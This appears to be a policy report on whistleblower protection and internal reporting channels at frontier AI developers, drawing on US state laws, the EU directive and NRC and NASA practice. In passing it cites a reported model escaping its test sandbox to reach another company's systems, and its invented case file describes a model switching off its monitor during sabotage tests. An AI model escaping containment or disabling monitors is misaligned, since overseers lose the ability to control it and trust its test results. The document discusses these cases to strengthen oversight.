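A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The whistleblower chapter then covers risks from any of that company's "foundation models", which are general-purpose models of any size, so a covered employee can also warn about smaller models.

The main alternative is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Illinois has used this standard for employees in general since January 2025, and New York's section 740 uses it too. The employee has to show something about the harm, so the standard can cover conduct that no legislature has banned. This is useful in a new industry, where dangerous practices may appear years before anyone regulates them.

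Federal employees have been protected under a similar standard for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), which concerned a police chief who had warned about understaffing, a federal appeals court listed three factors to consider: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how serious it would be. A warning that a faulty safety control could let a model into a hospital's network next month would probably qualify, but a general belief that companies are developing AI too fast probably would not, because it is not specific.

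In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) gave the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation that year and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who had foreseen this could have described a concrete danger but might have struggled to name a law that the test would break. SB 53 would probably not have protected the employee unless they could also show a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

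Breaches of a company's own safety framework are easier to report. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Because a breach of the framework violates state law, covered employees can report it without proving any danger, and other employees can report it under section 1102.5. This may prove to be the most useful protection in SB 53 for ordinary staff, although they will have few clear breaches to report if the company's framework is vague or promises little.

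The EU directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in the fields it covers, including acts that follow the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. It does not protect reports of danger that involve no such breach. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a release that would be dangerous but lawful in California might be a breach in Europe.

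### Who may receive the report

Under SB 53, a covered employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press or outside researchers. A company lawyer may not qualify, since they may be neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee. Illinois adds its emergency management agency as a recipient. Its amended Whistleblower Act also protects good-faith disclosure of any violation of the new AI law without naming a recipient, whereas the paragraphs on other kinds of violation do name recipients. Read literally, that might protect an employee who went to a newspaper, but relying on this reading would be risky until a court has ruled.

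Large frontier developers in California must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger or violation exists, which is a lower standard than the one for protection from retaliation. The company must update the employee each month on the investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

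The quarterly duty helps keep warnings from being softened on their way to directors, who should receive the concern itself along with management's answer. But a quarterly report can come too late for a concern about next week's release, and this chapter does not require directors to act on it. Connecticut's 2026 law goes further by requiring frontier developers to investigate reports and take immediate action to eliminate dangers (Holland & Knight, 2026). Large developers there have until 1 January 2027 to set up their process, according to Ogletree Deakins.

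An employee who suffers retaliation under SB 53 can sue, with the same contributing-factor test and heavy burden on the employer as under section 211. A judge may also temporarily block the retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. Illinois's SB 315 creates no private right to sue, so workers there depend on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which offers reinstatement, back pay and a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee.

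New York's section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). However, the office's powers mostly concern illegal practices.

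In the EU, a worker may report through the internal channel or directly to the public authorities. The directive also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. None of the US laws written for AI companies has an express rule like this.

Legal protection can depend on who receives a whistleblower's report, as the Supreme Court case *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) shows. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed Somers, who had not contacted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal financial regulator. Somers sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers but defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information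 "to the Commission". The justices unanimously held that this definition applied, so Dodd-Frank did not protect an employee who had reported only inside the company.

Congress had closed a similar gap for nuclear workers in 1992. For AI staff, the ruling matters when a safety concern is also a securities matter, such as when a company has misled investors about its testing. An older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, still protects internal reports, but mainly at publicly traded companies and with a much shorter deadline for filing a complaint. An employee who wants Dodd-Frank's stronger remedies has to tell the SEC before the retaliation happens.

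Financial rewards may have the same effect. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, according to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). But the SEC's awards fell steeply in fiscal 2025, to $60 million. A drafter who wants staff to raise concerns with managers first should avoid a definition like Dodd-Frank's, which penalises staff who do so.

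### Which contracts to override

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The Institute for Law & AI said the promise would have covered even criticism based on public facts. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

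Retaliation is usually only a possibility, but here the company had stated the penalty in advance, and an employee who refused the terms could expect to face it. The terms also affected former employees, who might otherwise have been the freest to speak because they no longer had a job to lose.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later quoted the letter's statement that companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over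 risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure if other channels failed.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making, enforcing or entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The word "contract" improves on an earlier draft, which banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy". The Institute had warned that this wording might not cover individually negotiated agreements. Section 1102.5 still uses the older wording, so employees whom SB 53 does not cover have weaker protection. Connecticut's law also bans contracts that allow a developer to punish protected staff (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

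However, the ban covers only reports to the permitted recipients. A company could apparently still ask a covered employee to promise never to criticise it in public, as long as the contract allowed reports to managers and the authorities. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers people after they leave, since it defines a covered employee by current responsibilities. A revised version of OpenAI's 2024 terms might therefore comply with SB 53. The EU directive is stricter because no agreement can waive its protections, which extend to public disclosures that meet its conditions.

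Illinois law might address the equity problem differently. Since 2025, its definition of retaliation has included actions outside employment that would dissuade a reasonable worker from making a protected disclosure. Threatening to cancel earned shares seems to fit that definition, at least when the aim is to stop a report to the government.

Federal securities rules also offer some help. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, OpenAI staff complained to the SEC that the company's agreements violated SEC rules. But Debevoise observed in March 2026 that the SEC had given such cases less emphasis.

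By late 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind had petitioned managers to remove a non-disparagement clause that still binds them after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which drew on reporting by the Washington Post. Google replied that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones.

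Google's assurance has some value, but former employees cannot know whether later management will honor it. Even a clause that a court would probably strike down can keep people quiet, because few want to pay for a lawsuit to challenge it. If Google does not intend to enforce the old terms, it would lose very little by releasing staff from them in writing.

### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour a federal law, consider it the strongest proposal. The bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. It would cover reports made inside the company as well as outside, avoiding the problem in *Digital Realty*. It would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance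 to force disputes into private arbitration.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say this version also covers contractors and has the best chance of a vote, since Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They rate the whistleblower terms in a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, less highly.

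All three were still proposals in August 2026. S.1792 lapses unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it. Whether the amendment survives depends on the final text of the defence bill, which anyone advising AI staff in December 2026 would need to check. A federal law could also displace some state protections, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

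### Three disclosures compared

Three hypothetical cases show how these choices combine. Ana Ruiz tests models at a large frontier developer. She finds that a model due for release would write code that criminals could use to shut down hospital computers. No state or federal law forbids the release, and the company's published safety framework does not cover this risk. Ben Osei maintains servers at the same company and learns that managers skipped outside testing that the company promised in its framework. Chloe Lam is a self-employed tester who works from home under her own business name. She finds that a model has a serious chance of escaping its developer's control and causing mass casualties.

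Each person tells the company and then a public authority. The table assumes that they work in the place named, the year is 2027, and their beliefs are reasonable.

| Law | Ana: lawful but dangerous release | Ben: breached framework | Chloe: contractor's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, because a human directs the attack | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No, unless a court treats her as an employee |
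| Illinois | Yes, under the general Whistleblower Act | Not as a framework breach until 2028, when that duty begins | Probably not, because she meets all three conditions for exclusion |
| New York | Yes, under section 740 | Yes, under section 740 | Yes, under section 740 |
| EU | Only if the release also breaches the AI Act or other EU law | Only if skipping the tests breaches the AI Act | Yes, if the risk involves a breach of the AI Act |
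| S.1792 and the defence amendment, if enacted | Yes | Yes, if skipping the tests creates a substantial and specific danger | Yes, under the defence amendment |

New York protects all three through laws other than its AI law. California has the most detailed rules for AI whistleblowers, but it clearly protects only Ben, who relies on the older statute. Ana would have been better protected there if her finding had concerned help with a biological weapon, and Chloe if she had been an employee, though the authorities would need their information just as much either way.

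### Trade secrets, security and vague standards

Companies have a legitimate worry that if a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could hire an employee and obtain trade secrets under cover of whistleblowing. The Institute for Law & AI accepted this and added that weaker secrecy would reduce the incentive to invest in research. But the worry applies mainly to disclosures to the public or to rivals. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California also exempts reports by covered employees from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another agency.

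The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Ana could be safe from dismissal in New York and still face a trade secret claim if her report contained protected technical details. She could reduce that risk by describing what the model does without explaining how it works, though investigators might then find her report harder to check. Congress could solve this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

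The security objection seems stronger. A detailed report about a model's ability to help make weapons could help someone make them, and a state attorney general's hotline may not be equipped to hold such material. The Institute suggested that reports go to a designated government office with experience handling sensitive AI information and, if companies remained worried about secrets, that the law protect only reports made there. A single secure recipient would make leaks less likely, but the system would then depend on that office being competent and willing to act. A better compromise would probably be to reserve that office for hazardous technical details and leave other routes open for the warning itself.

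Critics can also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for companies to know which reports they must tolerate. California's numbers are much less precise in practice than they look, because an employee has to judge whether a possible accident would injure more than 50 people, and SB 53 gives no figure for how likely the accident must be. Courts have had decades to interpret the older phrase, but they have far less experience with dangers such as a model escaping human control, where experts disagree about the likelihood and timing. The first employees to bring such cases will be taking a risk under either standard.

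## Setting up the routes and handling a report

Legal protection makes it safer to give a warning, but someone still has to receive it and find out whether it is right. Who receives it affects how soon anyone can fix the problem and how easily a person with a stake in the answer can suppress the warning.

### Choosing the routes

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Line management | Can fix the problem at once | May have caused the problem |
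| Employee concerns program | Has inside access but sits outside the chain of command | Depends on executives for staff and budget |
| Board committee | Can question the chief executive | Meets rarely and has little technical staff |
| Outside body, such as an ombudsman or reporting service | Has no career at stake in the company | Sees only what the company or the reporter provides |
| Regulator | Can inspect, compel evidence and impose penalties | May be slow, or know less than the company does |

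It is sensible for staff to take ordinary problems to their line manager by default. In a brochure for nuclear workers, the NRC encourages them to tell their employer first but lets them come to the agency at any time. A rule that staff must always try their manager first would remove that choice and give early warning of the complaint to a manager who caused the problem.

Draft NRC guidance from 2004 recommended that investigators in an employee concerns program be independent of the departments involved, answer directly to senior management, and have the documents they need. Staff should be able to reach the program in several ways, such as a hotline, a drop box or a visit. The location of the office also matters, because colleagues will notice who walks into a very visible one. The guidance also suggested exit interviews, since people who are leaving may mention things they would not raise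 while employed.

That design works less well when the complaint is about senior management. A board committee can handle those complaints instead. Since 2002, US law has required the audit committees of listed companies to have procedures for accounting complaints, including anonymous ones from employees, and a company could give a safety committee the same role for safety complaints. But part-time directors cannot inspect a pump or rerun a model's tests, so the committee would need a budget for its own experts. Without them, it would have to rely on the executives to tell it whether the complaint about them was true.

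A regulator has powers that no internal office can match. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, quoted Dale Klein, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on the agency's authority to take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas. Few AI companies face a regulator with comparable powers and technical staff, so their internal routes and outside experts matter more. A reasonable minimum is to let employees report to their managers, an internal office, and one recipient whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

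### Anonymous and confidential reporting

Anonymous reporting reassures people who trust nobody at the company, but it makes investigation harder. The NRC typically asks where and when a problem arose, whether the person saw it, who else knows, and which records to check. If an anonymous letter leaves out the date or the equipment involved, the agency can't ask the writer and may have to close the concern for lack of information. A confidential reporter can answer questions throughout the inquiry, but has to trust the recipient.

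A two-way anonymous channel avoids part of this trade-off. The company gives the reporter a case number and a password for an online mailbox, where both sides can leave messages. The NRC has a simpler version, in which callers who refuse to give a name can call back and identify themselves with an agreed code or a detail only they know. The method depends on the caller remembering to check back, so an urgent question may go unanswered.

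Caller ID can also undermine anonymity. NRC staff who take an anonymous call should record the caller's number if the phone displays it, then tell the caller and ask whether they may use it in an emergency. This is honest and could help in a crisis, but a caller who expected to be untraceable may well hang up. A company running its own hotline would do better not to collect the number.

In a small team, the content of a report often reveals who wrote it. Suppose a report about a plan mentions a remark made in front of five people. A manager with no other information has a one in five chance of guessing the author. But if one of the five had already objected to the plan, the manager may think that person six times as likely to be the author as any of the other four. The manager's estimate is then 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 60 percent. Many reporters are in this position, because they have usually raised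 the concern with their supervisor first.

The person handling the report can make the reporter's identity harder to guess by widening the inquiry. Asking for all maintenance records from one quarter reveals less than asking for one record from 3 May. NRC inspectors normally examine an issue without acknowledging that anyone complained about it. A wider inquiry takes longer, and it does not help much when only two people could have known the fact in question. An honest intake officer will explain this limit before the reporter decides whether to go ahead.

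Confidentiality also has limits, which reporters should hear about at the start. The NRC may reveal a reporter's name because of a court order, an urgent safety issue or a wrongdoing investigation, among other reasons. If it investigates a retaliation complaint, it always gives the employer the complainant's name. A worker who is still worried can request a formal confidentiality agreement, which the agency does not grant routinely. Under such an agreement, staff must seek the worker's approval before revealing the name over an urgent safety issue. If the worker refuses, staff must take the matter to the NRC's commissioners.

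Confidential reporting is probably the better default for most organisations, with a two-way anonymous mailbox for people who will not report confidentially. Similarly, the draft NRC guidance described the most effective feedback process as flexible enough to reach people who want to stay anonymous.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

US aviation collects safety warnings separately from enforcement. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

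The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since then.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Experienced aviation staff read the report and may phone the sender with questions. They then return the strip as proof of filing, remove identifying details and add many of the reports to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Reports are confidential while staff can still ask the sender questions, and anonymous afterwards.

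Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet these conditions:

- They reported to NASA within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime, accident or lack of qualification.
- The FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years.

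The immunity gives people a personal reason to report their own mistakes, which a promise of protection from retaliation does not. However, it covers only FAA penalties, so an airline could still discipline the pilot. NASA also does not investigate whether each account is true. The system is good at revealing hazards that many people encounter, such as a confusing chart, but is much less suited to handling a claim that a particular manager is hiding test results.

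An AI version would also find it harder to keep reporters anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an account without names could come from almost any of them. But only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of one unusual test might identify both the company and the team. A shared reporting body could still work for near misses and common testing failures, as long as it published patterns and kept individual accounts private.

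### One concern inside the NRC

In a hypothetical case, Sam Whitlock, a technician at a nuclear plant, tells an NRC inspector on 1 June that crews are refitting worn seals on a backup cooling pump and that a supervisor has told them to record the seals as new. The NRC's internal directive, *Management of Allegations* (2024), governs how the agency handles the report.

The inspector cannot treat the conversation as off the record or reject it as too minor. Hawkins (2025), an NRC allegation coordinator, described the threshold as low, since a concern need not involve a potential violation. The inspector writes the account down, sends it to the regional allegation coordinator, and keeps no copy once it has arrived. The coordinator gives the case a number and tracks the two concerns separately. Staff can retrieve the file only by that number and may not enter Whitlock's name in the tracking database.

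The coordinator then sends Whitlock a letter that restates the concerns. If the letter mentions worn seals but leaves out the supervisor's instruction, Whitlock can correct it before anyone starts work on the wrong question.

| Step | NRC target | Date in Whitlock's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector forwards the concerns | 5 days | 6 June |
| Coordinator sends the acknowledgement letter | 30 days | 1 July |
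| Review board meets | 30 days, or as soon as possible for an urgent threat | 1 July |
| Coordinator sends a status letter if the case is still open | Every 180 days | 28 November |
| Staff finish evaluating a simple technical concern | Six months | 1 December |
| Review board looks again at an open technical concern | At six months, then about every four months | 1 December, then about 1 April |
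| NRC answers an objection to the closing letter | 30 days after receiving it | Depends on Whitlock |

The six-month goal comes from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*. It does not apply to wrongdoing, retaliation or complex safety questions, so it would cover the pump seals but not the false records.

A senior manager chairs the review board, which also includes the coordinator and at least one other responsible person. Because Whitlock alleges wrongdoing, an investigator and a lawyer should attend too. The board judges the safety significance of each concern, then assigns the work and sets completion dates to match. If the pump is the plant's only working backup, the seals could be an "overriding safety issue", the NRC's term for an actual or potential threat that needs prompt action. If two other pumps are available, the board would probably schedule the concern after more urgent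 ones.

Until the board meets, staff are generally not allowed to check whether the allegation is true or discuss it with the company. This prevents a well-meaning inspector from alerting the supervisor, but it can delay action by a month. Managers can act sooner in an urgent case, so it matters a lot whether the inspector and the coordinator recognise the urgency on the first day.

The board must then choose who will look into each concern. The NRC can inspect the pump itself, or it can describe the concern to the company and ask for a written evaluation. NRC policy favours asking the company whenever possible and appropriate. The company has the equipment and records at hand, bears the main responsibility for safety, and can start repairs immediately. The answer also gives the NRC some idea of how the company treats employee concerns.

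POGO objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management failures. A 2007 case at the Peach Bottom plant supports the objection. A letter to the NRC alleged that guards were sleeping on duty, and the agency passed the concern to the plant's owner, Exelon, which did not substantiate it. Later that year, a television station obtained a guard's video of colleagues asleep. NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010) says it was revised partly because of changes that a panel of senior executives recommended after reviewing allegations about inattentive guards.

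Under the current directive, staff generally should not refer a concern if that would expose the reporter or compromise an investigation, or if the concern is about senior managers or the people who would receive the request. Whitlock's concern about the records should therefore go to the NRC's investigators. The board would probably also hold back the question about the seals, since it would warn the supervisor that someone had talked. If there were an overriding safety issue, the agency would normally tell the company at once despite these considerations, and try to let Whitlock know.

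When the NRC refers a concern to the company, the company has to explain how it chose its interviewees and samples, and how independent its reviewers were. NRC staff must then verify parts of the answer. Acceptable methods range from a fresh inspection to confirming that the documents the company cites exist and are relevant. That last check would not catch a careful evasion. At Davis-Besse, the inspection tapes existed, but the company's account of them was wrong. Referral seems reasonable when the NRC can check the answer against physical evidence, and much less so when the question is what managers knew.

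At the end, Whitlock receives a letter with the NRC's findings on each concern. The NRC might confirm that crews reused seals but conclude that they were still within their permitted life. The directive requires staff to acknowledge the facts a reporter got right even when they find no safety problem, which gives the reporter a reason to raise concerns again. For sensitive security matters, the letter may contain little or no explanation. If Whitlock objects, the review board must meet again, but the same office reconsiders its own work.

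The NRC also has a rule for allegations still open when it is about to make a licensing decision. Staff must assess how serious each one would be if true, and recommend whether to delay or restrict the licence. Where possible, they do this at least 30 working days before the company expects to be ready. Any organisation with a launch or release date could copy this, because even a correct finding is of limited use after the decision.

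### How content gets lost, and what preserves it

A report can pass through every step on time and still lose its main point before it reaches the decision maker, most often because it was summarised. "Sixty of 200 tests crashed" becomes "some tests were incomplete", which is true but doesn't alarm anyone. The remedy is to keep the original text in the file, attach it to every later summary, and have the reporter approve the new wording. If the NRC had received all the drafts of the Davis-Besse letter together, it could have seen the wording change.

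A company's lawyers have to consider how a document would look in court, so they may prefer vague wording where an engineer needs a number. They also have legitimate reasons to remove trade secrets or personal details. A good procedure lets them write a separate note of advice and mark proposed redactions, but does not let them edit the original report or the investigator's findings. Directors should be able to read the full version. Involving lawyers early also helps. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) recommended this for the NRC's own documents when a legal question is new or unusual.

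People can also alter or remove records after the event. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before:

- fingerprint 1 = hash(entry 1)
- fingerprint 2 = hash(entry 2 + fingerprint 1)
- fingerprint 3 = hash(entry 3 + fingerprint 2)

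If someone rewrites entry 1, fingerprint 1 no longer matches, and neither do the two that follow. A person with full control of the system could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the office should regularly send the latest one to someone outside its control, such as the chair of the board committee. A report that nobody entered will not appear in the log, so the reporter needs a dated receipt. The log can show what people wrote and when, but not whether it is true.

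A manager implicated in a report should not receive it, choose the investigator or edit the result. The simplest safeguard is a written list of alternates, so that a complaint about the head of safety goes automatically to a named director. California's SB 53 similarly excludes accused officers and directors from the quarterly disclosures. The NRC sends complaints about its own staff to its Inspector General, keeps the related records out of the ordinary allegation file or redacts them, and does not discuss the matter at the review board.

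An appeal catches errors that remain after these steps, if someone new hears it. The reporter should be able to argue that the investigator answered the wrong question or ignored a record, and should get written reasons. To keep the workload manageable, an organisation could limit appeals to one per concern unless new evidence appears.

### Dissent among the NRC's own staff

Sometimes everyone knows about a concern but people disagree about what to do. The reporter then needs a way to present a contrary view to the decision maker. The NRC has two procedures for this, one for before the agency decides and one for after.

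The non-concurrence process applies to documents still in draft. Before the agency issues an important document, the responsible staff and managers sign to show they concur. An employee who disagrees can decline to sign and explain why on the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page*. According to Lutz and Cole, managers must summarise the objection in their own words, and the dissenter must sign off on the summary before the matter proceeds. This step takes little effort and is an effective protection against softening the objection, because a manager who has missed the point finds out immediately.

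A differing professional opinion challenges a position that the agency has adopted. Traditionally, a small panel has reviewed the opinion and a senior manager has decided, with a right of appeal. The procedure does not require the dissenter to sign off on a summary, and Lutz and Cole recommended adding that step. Under the NRC directive, employees keep their right to take a safety concern to the Inspector General, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress, whether or not they use the procedure. *Whistleblower Protection*, from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, directs staff who want anonymity to the office's hotline, because the federal whistleblower law does not guarantee confidentiality.

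Some dissents reach decision makers along with the proposal. In a paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence over how inspectors screen their findings. NRC's *Differing View*, an enclosure to another paper, recorded that specialists, including the agency's petition coordinator and a senior attorney, thought proposed changes to the public petition process were unnecessary because the agency had updated it in 2019. A commissioner who read it would learn that people who ran the process opposed the changes, which a summary of "staff views" could easily have hidden.

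Dissenters do not often win outright. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion in 2013, arguing that the reactors should not run until the company had shown that their equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected the opinion in 2014, and then rejected his appeal. But Peck did get a written technical answer, which outsiders could examine once the documents became public.

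Lutz and Cole drew on a June 2025 workshop and interviews with former NRC commissioners, managers and staff. One participant said, "I shudder to think" what would happen without differing opinions, and a former branch chief said many significant concerns might otherwise have gone unaddressed. Others complained that cases could take years and that some managers lacked the technical confidence to settle them. Some dissenters had only wanted the agency to record their view. Lutz and Cole work for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing, so their support for keeping the procedures is somewhat more credible. But the participants spoke from memory and without attribution, and Lutz and Cole did not count how often a dissent changed a decision.

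In March 2026 the NRC shortened both procedures. Congress had asked it, in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, to make the effect of a dissent on schedules proportionate to its safety significance. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported these targets, in business days:

| Procedure | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 on average or typically | 11–15 |
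| Differing professional opinion | 135, a goal the agency sometimes missed | 11–21 |

NRC staff now screen each dissent for safety significance and check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. The people assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. That change seems clearly good, since reviewers used to fit the work around their normal jobs. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said the reviews would be just as thorough. In two trials of the new non-concurrence process, the agency took an average of 7.5 days.

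Two trials are little evidence of thoroughness, and neither involved a differing professional opinion. The screening is also risky because it measures something people often disagree about. In 2000 many staff at Davis-Besse would have rated dry boric acid as a minor problem. A check for earlier decisions could likewise have screened out yet another request for access doors. The agency could reduce this danger by letting the dissenter challenge the ranking and reopening a case when new evidence appears. Lutz and Cole pointed to an NRC process for minor inspection issues that already allows reopening and requires staff to write down why they stopped.

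Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, out of thousands of agency decisions, so slow cases can hardly have been a major cause of delay across the NRC. Use may be this low because informal discussion settles most disagreements, or because few people want to oppose their managers in writing.

On 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman about the regulatory overhaul under Executive Order 14300. They counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and asked for every non-concurrence and differing opinion on these changes, with management's responses, within 15 days (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

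Such a request is possible only because dissenters put their objections in writing. It lets legislators see where the agency's own experts disagreed without having to find a whistleblower. It could also make some employees more cautious, if they fear that a technical objection will be used in a political dispute with their name attached. An organisation that copies these procedures should decide in advance which outsiders may read a dissent and whether the author's name stays on it.

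### A worked case file

The following case is invented. Joan Pell is one of four people who test models at a frontier AI developer. The board will decide on 24 March whether to release a new model. The draft release paper states that the model "passed the sabotage test in every valid run". Pell writes to the company's concerns office:

> We started 200 runs. Sixty crashed, and our team lead left them out. I have read 25 of the crash logs. In six, the model had turned off the monitor before the crash. I think he is hiding this.

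| Date | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The office logs Pell's message and sends her a receipt with its fingerprint | She can prove what she reported |
| 3 March | An intake officer restates the report as two concerns: missing results and deliberate concealment. Pell changes "some runs" to "60 of 200" | The reporter approves the summary |
| 4 March | A review group ranks the case as urgent. The head of testing, who signed the release paper, takes no part | The implicated manager has no control |
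| 5 March | The office requests the logs of every test since January | The request does not point to Pell's team |
| 12 March | An engineer from another department finishes reading all 60 crash logs | The finding rests on independent evidence |
| 15 March | A company lawyer suggests writing "a number of runs were incomplete". The office files the suggestion separately and keeps the figures | Legal advice does not replace the finding |
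| 17 March | Pell receives a closing letter on both concerns | She can check the reasoning |
| 19 March | Pell appeals because the release paper still says "passed". An adviser to the board's safety committee agrees to hear the appeal | Someone new reviews the dispute |
| 22 March | The adviser attaches Pell's dissent to the release paper | The board sees the disagreement |

The engineer found that the monitor was off in 11 of the 60 crashed runs. A maintenance script had caused two of these, leaving nine unexplained. If all nine were failures, the model failed in 9 of 200 runs, or 4.5 percent, where the release paper implied zero. The office therefore substantiated the first concern. The written rule that excluded crashed runs was a poor one, but the team lead had followed it and nobody had concealed it, so the office did not substantiate the second concern.

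Under the NRC's ordinary timetable, the review group could have met as late as 1 April, a week after the release decision. The company avoided this by working back from the board meeting to set the schedule.

The board receives a two-page summary, with Pell's original message and management's response behind it. Her message appears without her name or the reference to her team lead, and the committee chair holds the full text. The summary begins:

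> The model did not sabotage the test in any of the 140 completed runs. In nine of the 60 crashed runs, the monitor was off and we do not know why. Management considers the crashes a software fault and recommends release. A staff member disagrees and asks the board to wait until the team has repeated the crashed runs. The adviser supports that request.

The team has only four people, so colleagues may still guess who wrote the dissent. The intake officer warned Pell about this on 3 March, and Pell chose to go ahead. The board postpones the release by ten days so that another team can repeat the 60 runs, and it records its reasons in the minutes. The next morning, the concerns office sends those reasons to Pell.

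## Measuring a channel from its records

The people who run a reporting channel can learn from its case records how many reports came in, what became of them, and how long that took. The table below applies six measures to an invented company with 2,000 staff. In one year, its concerns office received 24 reports, half of them anonymous, and closed 20. Of those 20, six were at least partly true, nine were untrue, and five lacked the information needed to decide. The office rated eight of the 24 reports as serious. Staff took four other concerns straight to a regulator.

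| Measure | Formula | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Reports ÷ staff × 100 | 24 ÷ 2,000 × 100 = 1.2 |
| Share substantiated | Reports found true ÷ reports found true or untrue | 6 ÷ 15 = 40% |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | 12 ÷ 24 = 50% |
| Time to close | Median days from receipt to closing letter | 30 days |
| Share reaching a decision maker | Serious reports that a decision maker read before deciding ÷ serious reports | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
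| Outside-to-inside ratio | Reports to regulators ÷ reports to the company | 4 ÷ 24 = 0.17 |

### How the measures can mislead

The number of reports depends heavily on which ones a company records. NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case management software, publishes yearly figures from its customers' records. In its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), organisations that logged reports from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees in 2025, compared with 1.06 for those that logged only web and hotline reports. A company that starts recording conversations could therefore double its figure without anyone speaking up more.

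Many reports have nothing to do with physical danger. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies about the year to June 2025, and about 68 percent named workplace mistreatment, disputes or grievances as the most common subject of reports. An organisation worried about accidents should count its safety reports separately, because a surge of complaints about one bullying manager could otherwise hide a fall in warnings about hazards.

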